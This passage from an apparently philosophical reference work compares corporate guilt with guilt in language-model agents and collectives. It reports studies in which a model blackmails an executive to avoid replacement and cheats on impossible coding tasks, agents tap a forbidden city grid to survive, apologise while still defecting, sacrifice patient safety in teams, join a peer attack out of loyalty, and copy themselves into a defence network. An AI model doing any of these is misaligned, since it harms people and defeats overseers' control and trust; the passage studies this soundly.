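The profit motive might explain Rio Tinto's conduct without excusing it. Hess (2025), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, argues that what firms owe others is an ordinary moral question. For decades people have discussed it as a question of "social responsibility", and early writers on that subject expected firms to help solve problems as large as urban decay. Hess objects that this approach invites private companies to do the work of governments. She thinks Milton Friedman, the economist famous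 for saying that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, was partly right.

On this approach, one can criticise Rio Tinto without any theory of how companies should improve society. It had promised to consult people about places that mattered to them, and it withheld the information they needed. Björnsson and Hess note that even Friedman thought companies should pursue profit without deception or fraud. It remains uncertain whether Rio Tinto deceived the PKKP, and the committee described the case as corporate incompetence at best and deliberate misdirection at worst. But someone who breaks a promise to a neighbour through incompetence still owes an apology, even if she was trying to earn money for her family.

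The clearest difference between corporations and psychopaths is that a company can often install the mechanisms of guilt it lacks, as Björnsson and Hess argue, whereas no psychopath can do that for himself. Rio Tinto built something like these mechanisms in 1995, managers took much of it apart in an ordinary reorganisation, and the company began rebuilding it after 2020. The 2025 agreement may last longer because the PKKP are a party to it, so Rio Tinto cannot simply drop it the next time it reorganises.

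## Guilt and apology in individual language-model agents

Rio Tinto kept loading explosives after its heritage staff asked it to stop, but it did have staff who cared what happened to the shelters. Dan-Cohen's imaginary corporation of computers would have no such staff. Organisations can now move towards that kind of corporation by giving work to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. These agents apologise fluently, but their apologies are weak evidence of guilt because they learned to write from an enormous amount of text in which people apologise. It is more useful to measure what happens inside a model and observe what it does after it has harmed somebody.

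### A direction for each emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether each emotion corresponds to a pattern in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model developed by Anthropic, the AI company where they work. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each piece of text, and it updates them layer by layer as it computes what to write next.

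They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a guilty character had to show her guilt through what she did and thought. The team then ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

v(guilty) = average activation on guilt stories − average activation on all the stories

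They also removed patterns that showed up in emotionally neutral text, leaving a direction in activation space that they call an emotion vector. A vector is more active the further the model's activations point in that direction.

Vectors made from stories might only pick up quirks of those stories, so the team tested them on other text. In a large collection of documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded to messages that only implied an emotion, such as one from someone who had missed their mother's birthday and whose mother learned they had been at a party. The team also varied only the dose in a message from someone who had taken a painkiller and felt great. The "terrified" vector became more active as the dose rose to a life-threatening level, so it was tracking the message's meaning and not just its wording.

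The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding or subtracting them while the model was working, which they call steering. They first had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned its choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74). Adding the blissful vector as the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303.

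This resembles the perception claim, which says that emotions affect how much weight an agent gives to what it notices. But emotions can also distort an agent's view. When strongly steered towards bliss, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity".

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, it played an AI system at a fictional company and learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it slightly away from "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Steering in the opposite directions reduced it to zero. The test used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised that it was being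 tested.

Another test gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. On one task, the model cheated in 30 per cent of runs without steering, and in every run when steered towards desperation or away from calm. When steered towards desperation, it showed no clear sign of desperation in its writing, so an agent's tone is a poor guide to the states driving its behaviour.

### What the study found about guilt

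The "guilty" vector makes the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "blamed". When researchers steered the model with this vector and asked how an unspecified man felt, it generated an answer in which the man was ashamed and called himself a horrible person. When they asked how the model itself felt under the same steering, it generated an answer describing itself as attentive and ready to help, though uncertain how deep its feelings went.

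The team's main results on blackmail and cheating concern desperation, calm, anger, nervousness, happiness and sadness, so they do not show whether guilt would restrain a model as calm does. Nervousness comes closest to having this effect. Without steering, the model usually voiced some moral concern even when it blackmailed someone. When the team suppressed the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few reservations.

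The team also made vectors from conversations in which the two speakers felt different emotions. The vector for the other speaker's anger most resembled the vectors for feeling sorry, guilty, docile and regretful oneself. When the team steered the model with this vector and typed only "Hi, Claude", the model said it understood that the user was upset and apologised for the inconvenience. Strawson's followers also pair indignation with guilt, but they expect the guilty person to have done something wrong, whereas the model apologised because its activations represented an angry listener. The similarity between the vectors was modest, about 0.3 on a scale that runs up to 1, and the model had written the conversations used to make them.

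The model also showed something like indignation. Its "angry" vector was active while it considered a request to keep young, low-income players spending on a game of chance, and again while it refused to help exploit children. This was a reaction to wrongs against other people, whereas Acme's indignation concerned only a wrong against itself.

### Feeling and persistence

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions, and stress that their findings do not show whether the model feels anything. Some theorists think that emotions are fundamentally states of a living body, which would rule out feelings in a language model, while functionalists leave the possibility open. Sofroniew and colleagues take no side. Measurements of how a state affects behaviour cannot settle the question, because both camps can accept all of them.

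The other limit is that the team found no lasting emotional state. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the same vectors serve for the user, for a character in a story and for the model's own part in a conversation. To look for a lasting state, the team trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the hidden emotion far better than chance, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so the team suspected that it had learned incidental features of the training dialogues. They allow that their methods may have missed a lasting state, or that the model may rebuild an emotion when needed by looking back at earlier text.

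Persistence matters more for guilt, which Darin Strauss felt for decades, than for fear, which can serve its purpose in a few seconds. If Sofroniew and colleagues are right, a model might return to a guilty state whenever the record of what it did is relevant to what it is writing. They found no mechanism that would bring the state back if the record were deleted. In this respect, the model is more like a company, whose guilt depends on meeting minutes and policies, than like a person.

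### Which agents apologise, and what they do next

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test what agents do after harming one another. In this game, each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the paper's standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other gets 10. Each player therefore always does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

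The experimenters told the agents what had happened in the first round instead of having them play it, so that responses to each possible outcome could be compared. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness. After seeing each other's messages, both agents chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The team tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. They varied the penalties and, in most runs, also told the agents about one earlier round. This produced 8,640 records of two-agent games. In 480 of them, an agent that apologised could also compensate the other by taking over some of its penalty points.

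GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they defected and rarely otherwise. Claude and Mistral often apologised without cause. Claude sometimes apologised after both agents cooperated, though only in the version of the game where cooperators also got a fairly heavy penalty. Mistral nearly always apologised after it cooperated and the other agent exploited it. When the agents knew about an earlier round, Mistral apologised slightly more often for being exploited than for exploiting. Claude's apologies also depended on who had apologised in the previous round. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both had apologised, but only 23 per cent of the time if only Claude had.

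The table shows what each model did after a round in which it exploited its partner. The first column of figures comes from games without compensation, and the others from games that allowed it.

| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Paid compensation | Cooperated after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 | 5 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
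| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved most like someone who regrets what she did. They apologised when they were at fault, and whenever they paid, both agents cooperated in the next round. Claude's apologies were also a sign that it would cooperate, since it cooperated only 41 per cent of the time when it had exploited its partner and did not apologise. Its payments were a weaker sign, because both agents cooperated after 3 of its 14 paid apologies, compared with 9 of its 16 unpaid ones.

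Mistral was the clearest case of an agent that apologised and went on defecting. When it knew only that its partner had exploited it, both agents apologised and then defected in all 30 games without compensation. After rounds in which both had defected, Mistral cooperated about half the time if it apologised and 94 per cent of the time if it did not. When Claude said it was apologising for exploitation to repair trust, both agents cooperated next in about 74 per cent of games, compared with 23 per cent when Mistral gave the same reason.

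Mistral was not necessarily being hypocritical, because some agents seem to have mixed up the game's labels, which were "Option A" for defecting and "Option B" for cooperating. One Claude agent suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA", and another paid two points, recommended Option A and then chose it. In all 30 cases where Mistral was exploited in the games with compensation, it expressed regret for its choice, recommended that both choose Option A, and then chose it. Ufeoshi and colleagues cannot tell whether this was persuasion, a misreading of the rules or a mismatch between the message and the choice.

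They also say that their measures do not show remorse. The agents chose for themselves whether to apologise and pay, so the figures don't show that apologising changed what they did next. The agents also gave up less by paying than it seems, because the experiment ended after the next choice and the points had no later effect. The experimenters had assigned the move that each agent apologised for, so the agents, like the Mitsubishi executives, had not chosen the wrong.

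### Giving agents a guilt variable

Whereas Ufeoshi and colleagues looked for signs of guilt that the models already had, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tried to add some. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model must stay powered for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a small shared battery, give each other power, or tap a city grid, which yields 10 units at a time. The models are told that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it directly harms people and is forbidden.

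In the hardest version, every agent survives if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the two easier versions, the agents start with enough power to survive without taking any. The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever drew power from the grid, even though fewer than half its agents survived the hardest version. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew from it 36 times per run in that version, out of 52 possible turns, and about 25 times per run when its agents had plenty of power.

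Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the worst offenders a number representing guilt, which they named "cortisol" after the stress hormone. It rises by 10 when an agent taps the grid and falls by 1 each turn. While it is high, the agent's description of its situation includes the sentence "I feel a strong sense of guilt" and another about an impulse to correct the mistake. A second number, "endorphin", represents satisfaction and rises when agents share power or meet. The table shows how many times the four agents tapped the grid per run, on average, in the hardest version.

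| Condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither variable | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Guilt and satisfaction, plus a memory of past guilt | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Instructions that describe the feelings in advance | 8.5 | 20.8 |

Guilt accounted for most of the effect, but in the version with the most power, Qwen did almost as well with satisfaction alone, so the result may not hold everywhere. Agents with the guilt variable also apologised, invited the others to talk and gave power away. Mohammadi and Yavari say the agents did this without instruction, but a sentence about an impulse to put things right is close to an instruction.

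The last row is meant to show that the variable does more than a moral rule in the prompt. It clearly does for Qwen in the hardest version, but the two methods came out about equal for Gemini. When power was plentiful, the advance description worked better for both models.

The agents given a description of guilt in advance sometimes planned for it. One Gemini agent planned to tap the grid and then share power with another agent to relieve its guilt. Mohammadi and Yavari call this transactional morality, and it resembles how some firms calculate the cost of an apology before they do the harm. They think their guilt variable prevents such planning because the guilt arrives only after the act. But an agent with a written memory of its guilt can also anticipate it, and the agents with such memories tapped the grid least in the hardest version. A reminder of its own past guilt may deter an agent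 better than a general description does, but the experiment cannot confirm this because those agents also had the guilt variable.

### How much of guilt these agents have

On Björnsson and Hess's account, a guilty agent believes that it is to blame. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised as if they had kept track of who defected, which is a good part of that belief. Guilt also involves thinking that one cared too little about somebody, which a game about penalty points does not test. In DECIDE-SIM, the experimenters decided what counted as a wrong, and a program told the agent that it felt guilty. An agent that did some other harm, such as draining the shared battery and leaving the others to shut down, would have received no such message. Mohammadi and Yavari hope that future agents will identify wrongs for themselves.

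Attention to one's own blame is weaker still. The guilt message disappeared after about three turns, after which the agent could see the matter only in its written memory. Submissiveness, by contrast, is easy to produce. Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude apologize in response to only a greeting by steering it with a vector.

The agents did give something up, but not always for the people they had harmed. GPT-5.5 and Mistral paid the partner they had exploited. The guilty agents in DECIDE-SIM had harmed people in hospitals and homes, but they gave power to one another. They had no way to return power to the grid in the simulation. DECIDE-SIM also recorded the largest change in behavior, though even the agents with memory kept tapping the grid four to six times per run.

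The non-strategic feature is the hardest to find. In the apology game, the agents expected another round, so making amends was also a sensible way to get the other agent to cooperate. One Gemini agent that apologised, and then cooperated as it had promised, gave future strategic benefit as its reason. As with companies, a better test would be whether an agent makes amends for a harm that no one else knows about.

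Even if an agent passed this test, other people could adjust its guilt. Sofroniew and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be an assistant made its "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and its "playful" and "spiteful" vectors less active. They warn that training a model not to show negative emotions might only teach it to hide them. Anyone running Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation can remove the guilt by switching off one variable, and an organisation using many such agents could do this to all of them at once.

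## Whether collectives of language-model agents would be worse placed than companies

No company can switch off the guilt of its staff. But companies already lack much of what people want from a wrongdoer, so a collective of agents might not lack anything more. That depends on what we require of a group. The debate about companies has produced four standards:

- The group itself must feel the emotion, as Baddorf thinks.
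- Its emotion can come from what its members feel in their roles, as Rich and Collins think in different ways.
- It needs only functional equivalents of emotions, as Björnsson and Hess think.
- It must be able to take the victim's side with empathy, as Shoemaker thinks.

### Replacing Acme's staff

We can compare a company with a collective of agents by turning one into the other. The following thought experiment is this reference's own. It starts with Acme, Björnsson and Hess's chemical firm, and replaces its people with language-model agents in four steps:

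1. Agents run the production line, the purchasing and the accounts.
2. Agents deal with the public, which includes reading letters from people who live by the river.
3. Agents replace the managers, the environmental staff and anyone who investigates what went wrong.
4. Agents replace the directors and the chief executive.

Acme keeps its goals, its written policies and its human shareholders throughout.

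Suppose first that Acme itself has to feel guilty. It probably never felt anything, so it would have no feelings to lose at any step. On integrated information theory, it might become a slightly better candidate for consciousness, because it would no longer contain brains more integrated than itself. But Christian List's other reasons for doubting that firms are conscious would still apply.

If Acme's guilt has to come from its members, Acme loses its capacity for guilt gradually. On Rich's account one employee's guilt can be enough, so Acme could still feel guilty until the last director left. But a director can feel guilty only about what she hears about. After step 2, the widow who scattered her husband's ashes by the river writes to an agent. If the agent files her letter as a general complaint, no human at Acme reads it.

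Storrs-Fox raises a similar worry in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*. He thinks a company such as Boeing understands moral matters through its people, and would still understand them if AI agents replaced some of those people. But the company would be to blame for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act, which requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the act about. He leaves open which parts are appropriate. He also thinks we could not always blame the remaining people as a group, since people scattered among AI agents may be no more of a group agent than a university's left-handed staff.

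At step 3, Acme might be to blame for building a new production line, which its directors approved, but not for a leak that began when an agent raised the amount of solvent. People by the river would probably not accept this. They could appeal to Schwenkenbecher's view of companies with defective structures. On that view, if the directors put agents where no person would notice a leak, Acme is to blame for doing that.

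If functional equivalents of moral emotions are enough, Acme need not lose anything by replacing its staff with language-model agents, since its votes and policies could guide agents as they guided people. But two parts of Björnsson and Hess's example depend on the staff. The agents would have to be as good at noticing moral reasons as the people they replaced. Part of Acme's reform was also unplanned, because employees picked up careful habits from one another. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones would pick up such a habit only if somebody had written it down.

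Shoemaker thinks companies have no empathy, so on his view the replacement takes none away. LeBar thinks executives can feel remorse on a company's behalf, as he believes Mitsubishi's did. If he is right, Acme loses this capacity for remorse at step 4.

| Standard | A company of people | A collective of agents | Where Acme loses something |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself feels | Probably not met | Probably not met | Nowhere |
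| Members feel in their roles | Sometimes met | Not met, unless agents feel | Influence from step 2, the last feeling at step 4 |
| Functional equivalents | Possible | Possible | Unplanned reform, mostly at step 3 |
| Empathy with the victim | Not met, or met only through executives | Not met, unless agents feel | Step 4, if executives could supply it |

The second and fourth rows depend on whether agents feel anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues took no position on that. If agents do feel, one that drafts Acme's apology might feel guilt on Acme's behalf, much as Collins describes.

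### Reasons to think a collective would be worse

Some philosophers think that language-model agents lack more than feeling. Keshet, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), argues that a language model is not committed to what it writes, and that the random variation in its output is not choice. Velasquez says that a company has only "as-if" intentions, but he accepts that its staff have real ones. If both are right, a collective of agents has only as-if intentions, and so do its members.

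Keshet's argument, however, is about single models. An Acme staffed entirely by language-model agents could have commitments in Björnsson and Hess's sense even if none of its agents did. Keshet thinks functionalist replies fail, so this part of the dispute depends on the older question of whether companies have real beliefs.

Copies of one model may share blind spots, whereas people in a company differ, and one of them may be bothered by what the others ignore. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each had to send a job to one of two services. They had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices. When they learned that service A had just completed a job, they could all choose A and leave B idle. To complete eight of the nine jobs, some of them had to choose B. If each had known the capacities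 and picked A with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. When all nine chose A, each agent had responded sensibly to the evidence, but the group completed fewer than 7.29 jobs.

The same thing could happen to the widow's letter, though the experiment has nothing to do with morality. If one copy treats the letter as only a general complaint, a second copy that checks its work may well agree. Using the same model throughout can also help, because a model that reliably spots such letters will spot them in every department. A collective could also mix models or give its copies different instructions.

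Discussion among agents does not necessarily correct a fault they share. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that, for each of six models, copies discussing dilemmas in groups of two or three were more willing than the model alone to harm one person directly to benefit others. Human groups shift the same way because they give more weight to consequences. Some of the models instead gave less weight to moral norms, as people with stronger psychopathic traits do.

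In a collective, apologies may also be more likely to have no effect on conduct. Mistral's agents apologised and went on defecting, but in that case the same agent did both. In a collective, one agent may apologise in a conversation that the agent in charge of production never sees. Companies have this problem too, since the press officer who apologises doesn't run the factory. But the press officer remembers the apology next month and may complain if the factory does the same thing again, whereas an agent remembers only what somebody has saved and given to it.

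People in New Orleans could not find a part of BP to be angry with, but they knew BP was to blame. With language-model agents, it may be hard to say even which collective did the wrong. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they connect the house through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the plan.

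This difficulty affects loose swarms more than a collective with a name, property and fixed roles. Giving agents a company's legal form might solve it, but *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, gives a reason for caution. Limited liability already creates moral hazard, because shareholders don't bear the full cost of what their company does, and similar protection for AI systems would make this worse.

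### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

Several experiments published in 2026 tested how groups of agents behave when no one is in charge of a problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents were asked to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both targets, so each had to sacrifice some safety or some savings.

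Each team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each of five Claude models about 30 times in each set-up. Teams mostly sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two.

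On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave. For the same reason, experiments that find signs of guilt in a single agent may be weak evidence about a collective.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether anyone had tested the whole sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. They then calculated how much better each set-up did than the ordinary team, before and after adjusting for these three behaviours. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across all five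 models.

| Set-up | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. The safety lead was a coder responsible for keeping the whole system safe, who could change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly affected testing or noticing, and probably helped by making the coders more cautious. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

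The 84 per cent may be too high. The model that read the transcripts had to quote evidence for each behaviour, but it already knew how each program had scored, which could have biased its judgment. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared teams of agents with single agents, not with teams of people, so their results cannot show that a collective would do worse than a company, where staff can also leave problems to one another, as Rio Tinto's did.

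These results concern organisation, not emotion, but they expose a weakness in proposals to give agents guilt. Mohammadi and Yavari's guilt variable rises when an agent does something forbidden. A coder in the sepsis teams could write its own part properly and never run the whole program, so it would not have triggered the variable even though the team's program sent patients home to die. This resembles Shoemaker's pure cases, in which a company does wrong though no member is to blame. Guilt about such a wrong can help only if someone has first made it a particular agent's responsibility.

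Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, tested up to five models in each, and compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. Agents in larger teams left more to others, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

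In another setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. When the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the coordinator 85 per cent. In 80 per cent of the Opus 5 teams' failures, some agent had all the facts by the end, but the team still had not booked the patient in time. This is worse in one way than what Schwenkenbecher thinks happened at Rio Tinto, where knowledge of the shelters never reached the people who could have acted on it.

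Three simple instructions, including one not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives, raised Opus 5's success across all the clinic scenarios from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. In a third setting, agents shared a food order or a booking, and often completed it before reading a message about what somebody needed. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in an ordinary rerun. Morrison and colleagues similarly require companies to have a procedure that feeds complaints into their decisions.

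Paliskara's teams were less like a company than Srinivasan's because the agents in them had no shared goal. These agents were more like customers' representatives than colleagues. Paliskara's remedies, like Srinivasan's, changed instructions and procedures, and the results don't show whether agents with something like emotions would have needed them.

### Comfort and help between agents

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides evidence closer to the empathy standard. It reports whether five models showed concern for another AI agent in seven situations. In one, the model managed an agent whose work had received abusive comments, and could comfort the agent or report the reviewer. On average, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a struggling agent 43 per cent of the time when they managed it, but only 14 per cent of the time when they did not. No model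 reported the abusive reviewer in more than 10 per cent of its trials.

Kind words and practical help did not always go together. Claude comforted others more readily than it helped them, and GPT did the reverse. Grok almost never comforted anybody, but it was the most willing to give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. The man who cannot climb his stairs might prefer Grok's approach. Shoemaker would say that neither comfort nor help gives him what he wants, since a model can provide both without seeing anything from his point of view.

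Cassel and colleagues call what they measured *apparent* regard, and they point out that a model that protects another agent may simply be avoiding whatever resembles harm. The recipients were all AI agents, so the results provide little evidence about concern for human victims. The researchers also found that Claude and Gemini showed more regard for agents of their own model family. If a collective consists of copies of one model, its members could therefore be kinder to one another than to the people they harm.

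Something like this may have happened in the Hugging Face incident of 2026, when AI agents cooperated in an attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues think it unclear whether the agents cared about one another or treated the whole swarm as themselves. Either way, their helpfulness to one another did not protect outsiders. Human loyalty can fail outsiders in the same way, since staff who cover for a colleague may do so out of affection.

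### Reasons to think the two are alike

Christian List has drawn the most direct parallel between companies and AI systems. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that a system has free will if it acts on its own beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. We have reason to think a system meets these conditions if we cannot explain its behaviour well without assuming them. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation works just as well. List thinks that suitably organised companies pass and that some AI systems could, and he calls them "two different examples of a similar phenomenon". He also compared the two in an earlier paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, where he considered whether either could bear responsibility.

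List thinks that free will does not require consciousness, but that moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think about right and wrong. Some philosophers think this ability does not require feeling either. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites an argument by Semler that a system could have the core capacities of a moral agent without felt experience.

Fourie's typology puts companies and collectives of language-model agents in the same class, since both are collective and non-human. He calls the moral agency of this class contested and that of a single AI system controversial, which is the more doubtful status. It would be strange if an agent became more likely to be a moral agent merely by joining others like it. The usual case for companies as moral agents, including Storrs-Fox's, relies on their having members who already understand right and wrong, and a collective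 of language-model agents has no such members.

A fully replaced Acme might compensate the people by the river just as the apologetic firm compensates the people its varnish injured, and nobody at either firm feels anything. For Björnsson and Hess, there need be no difference between the two firms. Collins, however, requires a capacity for guilt, which the apologetic firm has through its staff and the replaced Acme lacks. Collins could reply that we also blame a woman who feels no guilt today because she could have felt it. That makes sense for a person, who may yet feel guilty. It is less convincing for a firm whose staff would have to come to feel guilty one by one, without changing anything the firm does.

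### Reasons to think a collective could be better

Investigators can learn more about agents than about employees. The Australian committee had no direct way to check what Jean-Sébastien Jacques had known about the shelters. Paliskara and colleagues could check which facts were in each agent's input when it acted. If Acme's agents apologised to the widow, the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found might also let an investigator check whether concern for her had been active when they decided how much to pay. Shoemaker said that in BP's case there was no further fact of this kind to discover.

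But whoever runs the agents also controls the records and the training, and may not let outsiders see either. Finding a state that works like concern would still not show that anyone had felt the widow's loss.

People can also design a collective so that it loses something it needs when it does harm. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI agents run. Every act on its behalf would need a digital certificate, so that the act could be traced to that A-corp. The A-corp would own the computing power its agents need to pursue their goals, and could lose it by paying damages. Its managing agents would therefore have a reason to take care and to give power only to agents that shared their aims.

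Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to obey the law even if none of their agents cares about doing so. That is an advantage in a legal proposal, but such an A-corp would make amends only to protect its assets. By Björnsson and Hess's standard, amends made for entirely strategic reasons are not guilt. The humans who own the A-corp could feel guilty, but like a company's shareholders, they might have taken no part in the decision that caused the harm.

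An automatic commitment, like the trust fund that the varnish firm might set up, comes closer. Software could enforce one more strictly than a board enforces its policies. Just as Paliskara and colleagues blocked a checkout until an agent had read its messages, Acme could block all sales of its steel additives until a fund had paid everyone the pollution harmed. But whoever maintains the software can remove the block. When Rio Tinto dismantled its system for dealing with local people, former insiders told Parliament what had been removed. If agents had replaced everyone at Acme, there might be nobody to do that, so people outside the company, such as those who live by the river, would need to control the block.
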